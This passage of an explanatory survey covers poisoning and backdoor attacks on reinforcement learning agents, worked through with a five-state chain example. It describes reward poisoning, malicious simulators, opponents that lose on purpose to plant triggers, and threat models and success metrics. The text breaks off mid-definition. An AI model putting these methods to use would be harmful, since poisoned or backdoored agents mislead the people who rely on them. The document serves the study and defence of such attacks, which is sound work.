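# Attacks that teach reinforcement learning agents misleading rules, and how misleading behaviour is measured

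## What does it mean to teach an agent a misleading rule?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play video games, steer robots and choose what to recommend on websites. The agent learns its task from the rewards it receives and cannot check them against another source. An adversary who can alter those rewards, or another part of the agent's experience, during training can therefore make it learn a rule the adversary has chosen, in an attack usually called poisoning.

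A misleading rule has the form "in this state, take this action". It is misleading if an adversary caused the agent to learn it and it makes the agent do worse at its true task. This excludes bad rules that the agent learns without an adversary's influence, and cases where an outsider steers the agent towards a better action.

### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. A state might be a robot's position in a building, or the last few frames of a video game. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Many tasks are divided into episodes. When the agent reaches an end state or runs out of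 time, the environment resets and a new episode starts.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so the agent tries to maximise

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

A policy, written $\pi$, assigns an action to every state. To compare actions one needs the Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$: the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The best possible Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

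$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big],$$

and the optimal policy takes, in each state, the action with the highest $Q^*$. The difference between the best action's Q-value and an alternative's is the action gap.

The agent does not know $Q^*$ at the start. In Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest methods, it keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects the entry it has just tried:

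$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the old estimate toward the new evidence. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value in its table, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random to keep exploring. The update doesn't depend on where $r$ came from, so a false reward changes the table in the same way as a true one.

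### A chain of five states

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses an example small enough to check by hand. An agent moves left or right along a row of five states and receives a reward of −0.1 for each move. Reaching the goal at the right end brings an extra reward of 1 and ends the episode. There is a wall at the left end, so an agent that moves left there stays where it is and still receives −0.1. The discount factor is 0.9.

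We can calculate the true values by working backwards from the goal. In the state next to the goal, moving right earns $-0.1 + 1 = 0.9$. One state further left, moving right gives a reward of $-0.1$ and leads to a state worth 0.9, so its value is $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.71$. The next value is $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.71 = 0.539$, and the leftmost state's value is about 0.385. The value of moving left is $-0.1$ plus 0.9 times the value of the state the agent lands in.

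| State, from left to right | Q-value of "right" | Q-value of "left" | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the wall) | 0.385 | 0.247 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.247 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.710 | 0.385 | 0.325 |
| 4 (next to the goal) | 0.900 | 0.539 | 0.361 |

"Right" has the highest value in every row, so the true rule is to go right everywhere. A Q-learner that is not under attack learns this backwards from the goal. Suppose its table starts at zero and its learning rate is 0.9, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The first time it steps from state 4 into the goal, the entry for "right" becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and the second time 0.891. The entry for moving right from state 3 can rise only after that, because its update uses the estimate for state 4. False values spread the same way, from one state's entries to its neighbours'.

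The attacker wants the agent to learn to move left in state 1. An agent that follows this rule keeps walking into the wall and stays in state 1, except when it takes an occasional exploratory step. Its discounted reward from there is $-0.1/(1-0.9) = -1$, compared with 0.385 for an agent trained without the attack.

That loss, 1.385, is about ten times the action gap in the table. The Q-value of 0.247 for "left" assumes that the agent bumps into the wall once and then behaves sensibly, but an agent that has learned the misleading rule repeats the mistake on every visit. The attacker therefore has to overturn a gap of only 0.139, the smallest in the chain, to cause a loss of 1.385. Someone who watched the misled agent start only from the other states would notice very little, because it still walks to the goal from there.

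### Target policies and target states

The target policy, usually written $\pi^\dagger$, is the policy the attacker wants the agent to learn. In the chain, it is "left" in state 1 and "right" in the other three states. Only one of these four rules is misleading. The other three are correct, and the attacker still has to make sure the attack doesn't change them.

An attacker often doesn't care what the agent does in most states. Zhang and colleagues therefore let $\pi^\dagger(s)$ be a set of acceptable actions. If the set leaves out any action, $s$ is a target state. A policy that allows every action in some states is a partial target policy. In the chain, an attacker who cared only about the wall would have one target state, state 1 with the set {left}, and would accept any action in the other three. Partial target policies are more natural for larger problems. One of the experiments uses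 a ten-by-ten grid in which the target policies cover only some of the squares. A backdoor, a rule that applies only when a chosen signal is present, also fits the definition, with the states that carry the signal as its target states.

Some attackers want the agent to do badly but don't care which policy it learns. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), separates these non-targeted attacks from targeted ones, but notes that the distinction is slight because a non-targeted attack in effect targets every policy whose value falls below some level. The crudest non-targeted attack reverses the sign of every reward.

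On the chain, reversing the signs gives the agent a reward of 0.1 for each move and a net reward of −0.9 for entering the goal. Its best policy is to keep moving without ever entering the goal, which is worth $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. It would therefore learn "left" in state 4, next to the goal. In state 1, "left" and "right" are worth the same, because both keep it away from the goal. The reversal ruins the agent's performance but doesn't teach it the one rule the targeted attacker wanted.

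### Teaching a rule and fooling a fixed policy

In a test-time attack, which is better known than poisoning, the attacker disturbs what the agent observes after it has finished learning. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) explain the difference with the video game Pong in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*. The attacker changes some pixels on the screen, so the agent receives a false state $s'$ instead of $s$. It then carries out $\pi(s')$, say "down", when $\pi(s)$ would have been "up". The policy stays fixed throughout, so the agent plays as it did before once the altered pixels are removed.

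A training-time attack changes the agent's policy $\pi$, so the agent later takes the wrong action even when its input is accurate and no attacker is present. If the agent keeps learning from uncorrupted rewards, though, it may eventually unlearn the rule.

In the chain, an agent trained without tampering goes right in every state. At test time, an attacker could report state 3 when the agent is in state 1, or state 1 when it is in state 4, but the agent would still go right. To make it go left, the attacker has to tamper with its training. Policies that run on neural networks are more exposed to false reports at test time, because a slightly altered image may not match any state the network met in training, and its output for such an image can be badly wrong.

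Attackers settle for test-time attacks mostly because they lack access to training. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that interfering with training is not always feasible. Poisoning attacks vary considerably in how much the attacker must know and control.

The distinction is less clear when agents never stop learning. A recommendation system may treat clicks and purchases as rewards, and a conversational system may treat the user's mood as one. Zhang and colleagues describe a chatbot that greets people with a compliment and learns from their reactions. A friendly user's thanks count as a positive reward, while a hostile user feigns anger to produce a negative one. They also cite Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users deliberately taught racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. Tay illustrates hostile teaching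 in public well, but it is an anecdote and doesn't measure what altered rewards can do.

Agents that learn "in context" are a newer complication. They adapt to a task using a record of recent actions and rewards in their input, without changing their parameters. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) treats falsifying such data as poisoning at test time. For these agents, the timing of an attack doesn't reliably show whether it teaches them anything. An attack does teach the agent something if the agent bases its later behaviour on the falsified experience, even if the effect lasts only as long as the record.

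### Rewards that are wrong by accident

An agent can also learn to walk into the wall without an adversary. Suppose the chain's designer wants the agent to touch the wall once, perhaps to calibrate a sensor, and gives it a reward of 0.04 for each touch instead of the usual penalty of 0.1. Touching the wall forever is then worth $0.04/(1-0.9) = 0.4$, while walking to the goal from there is worth 0.385. The agent therefore stays at the wall, which is optimal under the rewards it was given.

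The resulting policy is the one the attacker wanted. Looking at the policy doesn't reveal whether an attack or a designer's mistake produced it, because the two cases differ only in how the policy came about. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, note that rewards derived from human feedback may be "noisy, imperfect, or strategically manipulated", and only the last of these involves an adversary. If the designer made a mistake, an engineer who reads the reward function will find the 0.04. After a poisoning attack, the reward function may still be correct as written, with the false numbers only in what reached the agent. Unlike a careless reward function, which stays the same until somebody fixes it, an adversary has a goal and can change tactics when somebody blocks one method of attack.

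Not every deliberate change to the rewards is an attack. In reward shaping, engineers add rewards that help the agent learn faster without changing the optimal policy. Ma and colleagues contrast this with poisoning, where the attacker wants the agent to learn a different policy while changing the rewards as little as possible.

### From policy teaching to policy poisoning

The formal study of this problem began with benign uses. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) asked how an "interested party" can influence an agent that it cannot command. Their examples are a teacher who gives gold stars, parents who want a child to come home after school, and a firm that offers discounts. The interested party may add rewards to some states, within a spending limit, but may not punish. Of the policies it can teach under these limits, it wants the one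 that serves it best. Zhang and Parkes proved that finding this policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

A companion paper by the same two researchers, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), mattered more for later work. It fixes one desired policy in advance and looks for the smallest incentives that would make the agent strictly prefer it. When the agent's own rewards are known, this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The program requires the desired policy to beat the alternatives by a small margin $\varepsilon$, so that the agent does not choose another policy because of a tie. When the agent's rewards are unknown, the interested party offers incentives, watches what the agent does, and narrows down what those rewards could be. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) developed this version further in *Policy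 teaching through reward function learning*, with methods that also cover partial target policies.

Research turned to attacks with *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017). Behzadan and Munir attacked a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from screen images, while it was learning to play Pong. The attacker could change the pixels but not the score. It first trained a policy for losing the game, then altered the images to induce that policy in the victim. The victim's rewards soon fell below those of an undisturbed learner and stayed there. Because the attacker kept altering the images throughout, the results cannot separate losses caused by a learned rule from losses caused by the ongoing deception. Zhang and colleagues list the work among test-time attacks, whereas Behzadan and Munir describe it as an attack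 on the learning process.

Ma and colleagues removed the ambiguity in 2019 by attacking a batch learner. Such a learner works from a fixed record of past steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. It estimates the environment from the record and computes the best policy for that estimate. The attacker edits the rewards in the record before learning starts and then has nothing more to do. If $\mathbf{r}^0$ stands for the original rewards and $\mathbf{r}$ for the edited ones, the attacker's problem is to

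$$\text{minimise } \|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}^0\| \quad\text{so that } \pi^\dagger \text{ is the only optimal policy for the learner's estimate.}$$

This is recognisably the companion problem from 2008, except that punishments are now allowed and the attacker's effort is measured by how much data is altered. In 2020, Zhang, Ma and colleagues extended reward poisoning to an agent that is still learning, where the attacker has to act step by step. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, let the attacker change the transitions between states as well as the rewards.

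Rakhsha and colleagues describe poisoning as mathematically equivalent to machine teaching, the study of how to choose the best lessons for a learning algorithm, with the adversary as the teacher. In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) study benign teaching, such as a dog trainer who cannot demonstrate how to fetch and has to rely on well-timed treats. They note that the target policy need not be optimal for the environment, and their theorems hold either way. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues continue the benign work and also use the term "target policy", studying how to teach one to several agents through bonuses and penalties that all of them will regard as fair.

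A result about how quickly a teacher can teach an agent therefore also applies to how quickly an attacker can mislead it, and a defence that blocked all outside influence on rewards would also block a helpful teacher. Only someone who knows the true rewards, a loss of 0.1 per move and a gain of 1 at the goal, can tell that "left" in state 1 is misleading. The agent has only the rewards that reached it, and "left" may well be the best action under those.

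## What is the attacker assumed to know and control?

The attacker who wants the agent to learn "left" at the wall could be a user who gives dishonest feedback, a hacker on the training computer, or the company that wrote the simulator. A threat model states what researchers assume about such an attacker. Two attacks can both be called reward poisoning but have such different threat models that a result about one doesn't apply to the other.

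Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks on agents that use neural networks by whether the attacker disturbs states, actions, rewards or the model itself. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of poisoning across machine learning, grades attackers by what they know. Comparing attacks on a learning agent also requires knowing when the attacker acts, how much the attacker is allowed to change and what kind of learner is under attack.

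### What the attacker can alter

Attackers can most easily tamper with rewards that come from the public. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a seller on a shopping site who posts fake purchases and reviews so that the site's ranking system promotes their product. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, point out that attackers can also alter a recommendation system's states and actions. A fake click changes the reward, raising a teenager's recorded age changes the state, and adding an item to the list of recommendations changes the action.

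A company that pays someone else to train its agent gives up much more control. In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues consider a dishonest training provider who can change the observations, actions and rewards at every step. They also consider a weaker attacker who only built the environment in which the customer trains the agent. This attacker can change the observations and rewards but not the actions, and has to be more careful because the customer can watch the training.

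Someone who publishes a simulator may not see the rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take in an action and return a state, while the user's own code computes the reward. The publisher therefore controls only the transitions and what the agent observes. In *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu (2023) studies attackers who change only the physical conditions of the training environment, such as the friction of a surface or the slope of a hill, and leave the agent's sensors and rewards working correctly.

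An attacker can also influence the victim through another agent. Developers often download a ready-trained opponent for their agent to practise against. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which this opponent makes only legal moves. In a competitive game, the victim gains when the opponent loses, so the opponent can reward the victim by losing on purpose.

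### When the attacker acts

An attacker who edits a fixed dataset, as in the work of Ma and colleagues, has an easier problem because all the data is available at once. An agent that learns as it goes produces new data each time its policy changes, so the attacker has to act without knowing what the later data will be.

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) distinguish two ways to attack a reinforcement learning agent. An inner-loop attacker acts during the episode. At each step, they see the current state, decide whether to alter it, see the agent's action and then set the reward. An outer-loop attacker waits until the episode is over, reads the whole record and alters parts of it before the agent learns from it.

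In the chain of five states, suppose the agent bumps into the wall once and then walks to the goal. Its rewards are −0.1 four times and then 0.9, which add up to 0.247 after discounting. An outer-loop attacker, who waits to see all of these rewards, can calculate this total and work out how large a false reward must be to outweigh it. An inner-loop attacker has seen only the −0.1 when they have to set the reward for the bump. They can calculate the rest only if they already know the environment and how the agent will behave, so waiting helps an attacker less when they have this knowledge.

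Rathbun and colleagues have given two different answers on whether outer-loop attacks require more access than inner-loop attacks. In *SleeperNets*, they wrote that both require the same access. In 2026, they wrote that outer-loop attacks need a "more pervasive adversary", often with malware that can reach the training machine's memory. The two answers assume different attackers. *SleeperNets* assumes a hacker who is already inside the machine and can reach both single steps and finished episodes. The later answer assumes the publisher of a simulator, who already takes part in every step but cannot reach the memory where the user's program stores its experience.

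### What the attacker knows

Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has almost complete knowledge. The attacker knows the environment's rewards and transition probabilities, knows the agent's learning algorithm and its settings, and reads the agent's table of Q-values at every step. Only the outcomes of future random draws are hidden. Seeing the table lets the attacker fit each false reward to the agent's current estimates.

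Most papers reduce this axis to the words "white-box" and "black-box", with "grey-box" for anything in between. The terms came from attacks on classifiers, programs that sort images or emails into categories. There, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's design, its parameters and its training data. An agent also has an environment, which the definition leaves out. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, adapt the list to agents by adding observations, actions, rewards and the learned policy, but they too leave out the transition probabilities. Authors have filled the gap in different ways, and the labels now contradict each other:

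| | Attacker knows the learner | Attacker does not know the learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker knows the environment** | Zhang and colleagues: "white-box" | Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues: "white-box"; Xu: "black-box" agent |
| **Attacker does not know the environment** | Sun and colleagues: "white-box" | Sun and colleagues and Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021: "black-box"; Xu: "double-black-box" |

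Attacks in the top right cell, where the attacker knows the environment but not the agent, have been called both white-box and black-box. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call their attacker white-box because it knows the environment, although the attack works on a broad class of learners and uses no details of any one of them. Xu calls an attacker with the same knowledge black-box because it doesn't know the agent. Sun and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker doesn't know the environment, and they use "white-box" to mean only that the attacker can copy the learner's policy instead of having to guess it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using "dynamics-agnostic", a term that specifies what the attacker doesn't know, for attacks that have to learn about the environment from interaction.

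A black-box attacker can still see a great deal. The one in Rakhsha and colleagues' 2021 paper starts with no knowledge but observes every state, action and reward. Research on test-time attacks has considered attackers with less access. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, earlier black-box attackers of teams of agents recorded at least what the agents saw and did, and used this to train a copy of the policy. The paper tests attackers who see only the observations, and others who see nothing at all. Even those who see nothing can add disturbances to what the agents observe, so the term "black-box" doesn't specify what an attacker can change.

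### How much the attacker may change

Zhang and colleagues limit the change $\delta_t$ that the attacker can add to the reward at step $t$, so that $|\delta_t| \le \Delta$, but don't limit how often the attacker can change rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require the total change over training to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average change per episode shrinks towards zero. Backdoor attacks usually limit the share of steps or states in which the attacker plants the trigger signal. Kiourti and colleagues needed to alter as little as 0.025% of the training data.

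Which of two attacks counts as smaller can depend on which of these limits is used. Suppose an agent takes a million steps in the chain. One attacker alters 0.025% of them, or 250 steps, and turns a reward of −0.1 into +1 each time, a change of 1.1 per altered step and 275 in total. A second attacker shifts every reward by 0.1, for a total of 100,000. A cap of 0.5 per step would stop only the first attacker, while a cap of 1% of steps, or of 1,000 on the total change, would stop only the second. A phrase such as "a small amount of poisoning" therefore means little unless the author says how the amount is measured.

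Sun and colleagues cap both the number of policy updates the attacker may tamper with and the size of the change to each. Other papers set no cap and instead have the attacker minimise the change. The minimum shows how much tampering an attack needs, but someone must still judge whether a real attacker could do that much without being caught.

### What kind of learner the attacker faces

Zhang and colleagues prove their theorems for plain Q-learning with a table. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cover any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero as training continues. The attack relies on this property, because such a learner soon settles on whatever policy scores best under the rewards it receives. The attacker only has to make the target policy score best, and doesn't need to know how the learner finds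 it.

The class of no-regret learners excludes plain Q-learning with a fixed exploration rate $\varepsilon$, because such a learner keeps making random mistakes and its average shortfall never reaches zero. A theorem about no-regret learners therefore doesn't cover it, although an attack may well work on both. In their 2020 study of poisoned environments, Rakhsha and colleagues ran experiments on a no-regret learner and on a Q-learner, but they note that the results don't show which types of learning algorithm are most vulnerable.

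Most agents of practical interest use neural networks, and for these the evidence comes mainly from experiments. The proofs for backdoor attacks typically show that the policy the attacker wants is the best one in the tampered environment, but not that training a particular network will produce that policy.

The table puts nine attacks side by side.

| Work | What the attacker alters | When | What the attacker knows or sees | Limit | Learner |
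|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2019 | Stored rewards | Before learning | The whole record and the algorithm | Size of the edits, minimised | Planner with a fixed record |
| Kiourti and colleagues, 2019 | Observations, rewards, sometimes actions | Inner loop | Each step as it happens | Share of states; rewards stay in their normal range | Neural network |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Rewards | Inner loop | Environment, algorithm, current Q-values | Change per step | Q-learning |
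| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | States, actions or rewards | Outer loop | Recorded experience; the policy, or a guess at it | Number of updates altered, and change in each | Neural network |
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021 | Rewards | Inner loop | Nothing at first; sees states, actions and rewards | Average change plus a penalty for steps off target, minimised | Any no-regret learner, many in turn |
| Rathbun and colleagues, 2024 | Observations and rewards | Outer loop | Whole episodes | Share of states | Neural network |
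| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Moves of an opponent | Inner loop | The game, and what the opponent observes | How often the opponent shows the trigger, and how much it then gives away | Neural network |
| Rathbun and colleagues, 2026 | Transitions and observations | Inner loop | The simulator and the agent's actions, but no rewards | Share of states | Neural network |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, 2026 | Rewards | Inner loop | The environment | Total change | Any no-regret learner |

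### Is the attacker too powerful to be real?

Xu argues that training-time attacks usually assume an "omnipotent attacker", which makes them unrealistic and little threat to real systems. Earlier backdoor attacks assumed that the attacker could read and write the victim's observations, rewards or policy. Liu and colleagues argue that anyone with such access would have no need to attack.

That is right about the policy, because someone who can rewrite it can put in any behaviour they like. It is less convincing about rewards, because the hostile user who feigns anger at a chatbot controls some of its rewards and nothing else. False rewards are that user's only way to change the chatbot's behaviour.

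The attackers in the formal models, however, are often much stronger than the people in the examples that introduce them. Zhang and colleagues' attacker reads a table of Q-values at every step, which no chatbot user can do. A dishonest seller can post fake reviews, but Rakhsha and colleagues let their attacker replace every reward of every learner, including rewards that come from honest customers. The examples show why someone might want to poison rewards, but not that this person could carry out the attack in the theorem.

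Demontis and colleagues agree that white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, are often unrealistic, but defend them as a way to find the worst case. They are the right choice for proving that a system is safe, because if an attacker who knows everything fails, so does any attacker who knows less and can alter only the same things within the same limits. But the success of an attacker who knows everything doesn't show that a hostile user could succeed, so a claim that a system is in danger needs to be tested with a weaker attacker.

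There is some evidence that attackers can succeed with less knowledge. Xu reports that in 2019 Huang and Zhu compared four attackers, called omniscient, peer, ignorant and blind, and that all four misled a Q-learning agent in experiments. However, all four could falsify the agent's reward signal.

#### Attackers who do not know the environment

In 2020, Sun and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the environment. They also assumed that the attacker could not explore it independently, since practising in a financial market, for example, could cost too much. The attacker learns about the environment only from the agent's experience, but must be able to read all of that experience and change some of it before the agent updates its policy.

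Rakhsha and colleagues also removed the attacker's knowledge of the learner and still proved that the attack works, with not much more effort than the best attacker with full knowledge needs. Their attacker needs many learners that face the same task one after another, because it uses the early ones to explore the environment. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with some probability. The chain breaks this assumption if all episodes start in state 3, because an agent that always goes right from there never reaches the wall. The attacker makes up for the missing knowledge with prolonged access and complete control of the rewards, and a seller with fake reviews has neither.

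Xu's attackers do not need to control the rewards, but they must be able to keep adjusting the physical conditions while the agent trains. When the attacker knows the environment but not the agent, it practises on a stand-in agent and then uses the same strategy on the victim. When it knows neither, which is called the double-black-box case, it has to infer what it can about both from the agent's recorded behaviour.

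#### Attackers who cannot touch the rewards

In the malicious simulator attack of Rathbun and colleagues, the attacker controls how the simulator carries out the agent's actions and doesn't use rewards. The attack assumes that acting at random is never part of the best policy, so the simulator can punish an agent that ignores the trigger by executing random actions for a while. The chain satisfies this assumption, since a random move is worse than "right" in all four states. Most tasks that anyone would train an agent for also satisfy it, which makes it a much weaker requirement than access to the rewards. The user still has to install the simulator and fail to notice that it sometimes carries out a different action from the one the agent chose.

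Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker's only access to the victim's training is as a player in the same game. Before the victim starts to train, the attacker needs a policy that plays well, another that loses quickly to any opponent, and a detector that infers the victim's moves from what the opponent can see. Preparing these requires a copy of the game and time to practise in it. The victim's reward must also depend on what the opponent does. With triggers in 3% of training, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in the best case, and the victim's returns fell by 80%.

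Liu and colleagues cite security audits that found exploitable flaws in more than 40% of models from outside sources to show that the danger is practical. The figure suggests that developers don't check their downloads carefully, but it isn't evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a practice opponent.

These later attackers are more believable because they need only what a supplier already has. The victim installs the simulator or the opponent voluntarily, so the supplier doesn't have to break into anything. Demontis and colleagues found that only about a third of the attacks they surveyed were black-box. They also found that nobody had tried any of the driving attacks on a real vehicle, perhaps because vehicles are expensive. Rathbun and colleagues have since triggered a backdoor in a small wheeled robot, making it accelerate into another robot at a crossing. They describe it as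 the first such attack to carry over from a simulator to real hardware.

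## How is it decided that an agent has been misled?

An attack on the chain of five states uses false rewards to change the agent's table of Q-values. The changed values alter what the agent does at the wall, and that alters its return, the total discounted reward it earns. Researchers have measured success at each of these steps. An attack can succeed at one step and fail at the next, so two papers that both report success may have shown different things.

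### The environment the agent sees

In their 2020 study of poisoned environments, Rakhsha and colleagues check whether the target policy is the best one under the altered rewards and transitions. They give every policy a score $\rho$, based on its expected discounted reward from the starting states. The target policy is epsilon-robust optimal if it beats every other policy in the poisoned environment $\hat M$ by a margin of at least $\varepsilon$:

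$$\rho(\pi^\dagger,\hat M)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi,\hat M)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\pi\neq\pi^\dagger.$$

Suppose episodes in the chain start equally often in each of the four states, and the attacker changes the reward for bumping into the wall from −0.1 to 0.05. Staying at the wall is then worth 0.5, while walking to the goal from there is still worth 0.385. Averaged over the four starting states, the target policy is worth 0.662 and the next-best policy, "right" everywhere, 0.634. The target policy is therefore epsilon-robust optimal for any margin up to about 0.029. If the attacker raised the reward to 0.1 instead, the attack would fail, because staying at the wall would be worth 1, "left" would also become the better action in state 2, and the target policy would no longer be optimal.

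The size of the margin depends on the scale of the score. The 2020 paper multiplies the discounted reward by $1-\gamma$, while the 2021 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues does not, so the 2021 paper's margin of 0.029 would be 0.0029 on the 2020 paper's scale.

Comparing the target policy with every rival becomes impossible as tasks grow. The chain has 15 rivals, but a task with a hundred states and four actions in each has more than $10^{60}$. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that checking only the rivals that differ from the target policy in a single state is enough. That leaves 4 comparisons in the chain and 300 in the larger task.

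Epsilon-robust optimality describes the environment, not what the agent has learned. An agent that plans perfectly in $\hat M$ will follow the target policy, but one that learns by trial and error may need a long time to find it. The definition also fails when some policies never visit some states. If every episode starts in state 2, the target policy and "right" everywhere produce exactly the same steps, so no false reward can make the target policy score higher. The agent may still have learned "left" at the wall during its exploratory steps. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat two policies that produce identical steps as the same policy. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, instead require the target policy to look better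 in every state, whether or not the agent goes there.

### The agent's own estimates

Zhang and colleagues read the agent's table directly. They define a set $\mathcal{Q}^\dagger$ of tables in which, in every target state, the best action the attacker accepts has a higher Q-value than the best action the attacker rejects. Their attack cost is the expected number of rounds, or steps of training, in which the agent's table lies outside this set:

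$$J_T=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbf{1}[Q_t\notin\mathcal{Q}^\dagger].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This attack cost counts only failure, so altering every reward adds nothing to it as long as each change stays under the cap. The measure is good for comparing how quickly attacks work. On the chain, one attack needed about 13 rounds to install the target policy, while another, which had a tighter cap and did not use the agent's table, needed about 9,400.

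The count is all or nothing, because a table that is right in nine target states out of ten scores the same as one that is right in none. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the number of target states captured,

$$\big|\{s\in S^\dagger:\pi_t(s)\in\pi^\dagger(s)\}\big|,$$

where $S^\dagger$ is the set of target states. This number explained a failure that the all-or-nothing count would have recorded without detail. In four experiments on longer chains and a grid, an attacker trained from scratch with a standard learning algorithm never captured all the target states. It captured only those that the agent visited often.

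A high count of target states where the agent follows the target policy does not always show that an attack worked. If all four states of the chain are target states, an agent that nobody has attacked already agrees with the target policy in three of them. Only state 1, where the target policy differs from what the agent would have learned without the attack, can show whether the attack worked.

### The agent's actions during training

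A learning agent may never settle on one policy, and an observer may not be able to read its estimates. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore count actions. The mismatch rate over $T$ steps is

$$\text{AvgMiss}(T)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}[a_t\neq\pi^\dagger(s_t)].$$

They also connect it to epsilon-robust optimality. For a learner that maximises its average reward per step,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AvgMiss}(T)]\le\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon\,T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T,\hat M)]+2\lVert V^{\pi^\dagger}\rVert_\infty\Big).$$

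Regret is the learner's total shortfall from the best policy in the poisoned environment. The last term is a constant that depends on the target policy's values, and $\mu_{\max}$ is at most 1. Every departure from the target policy reduces the learner's reward, so a learner with little regret cannot have departed often. If regret grows like the square root of $T$, training a hundred times longer cuts the bound about tenfold. Halving the margin $\varepsilon$ doubles the bound.

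Theorists describe a misled learner as one that follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of steps. Rangi and colleagues state a weaker result, that the learner executes the target policy $\Omega(T)$ times. This means at least some fixed fraction of the time, and even one tenth would qualify. But their theorem implies the stronger result. Their attacker intervenes exactly when the learner leaves the target policy, and the theorem bounds the number of interventions by roughly the square root of the number of episodes, so the share of off-target steps must shrink to zero as the number of episodes grows.

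The result also depends on whether the share is of steps or of whole episodes. An agent that departs from the target on 1% of steps, independently each time, will depart at least once in 63% of 100-step episodes. A Q-learner with two actions and a fixed exploration rate of 0.1 has a mismatch rate near 5% even when its Q-table is exactly what the attacker wanted, because half of its exploratory actions differ from the target action.

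In 2021, Rakhsha and colleagues folded failure and effort into one attack cost, the average over all steps of

$$|r_t-r'_t|+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[a_t\neq\pi^\dagger(s_t)],$$

where $r'_t$ is the false reward and $\lambda$ sets the price of an off-target step. The choice of $\lambda$ can decide whether an attack looks worthwhile. In the chain, an untouched agent that starts at the wall is off target on one step in four, so doing nothing costs $0.25\lambda$ per step. Paying a fully misled agent 0.05 instead of −0.1 for every bump costs 0.15 per step. With $\lambda=1$ the attack is cheaper than doing nothing, and with $\lambda=0.1$ it costs six times as much.

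### Actions that are nearly right

A robot arm chooses forces from a continuous range and will almost never produce exactly the target action. Xu and Singh measure how far it misses. Their distance $d$ is 0 or 1 for discrete actions. For continuous ones it is the ordinary straight-line distance divided by the largest distance between any two actions, so it also lies between 0 and 1. An attack is $(\epsilon,C,B)$-efficient if

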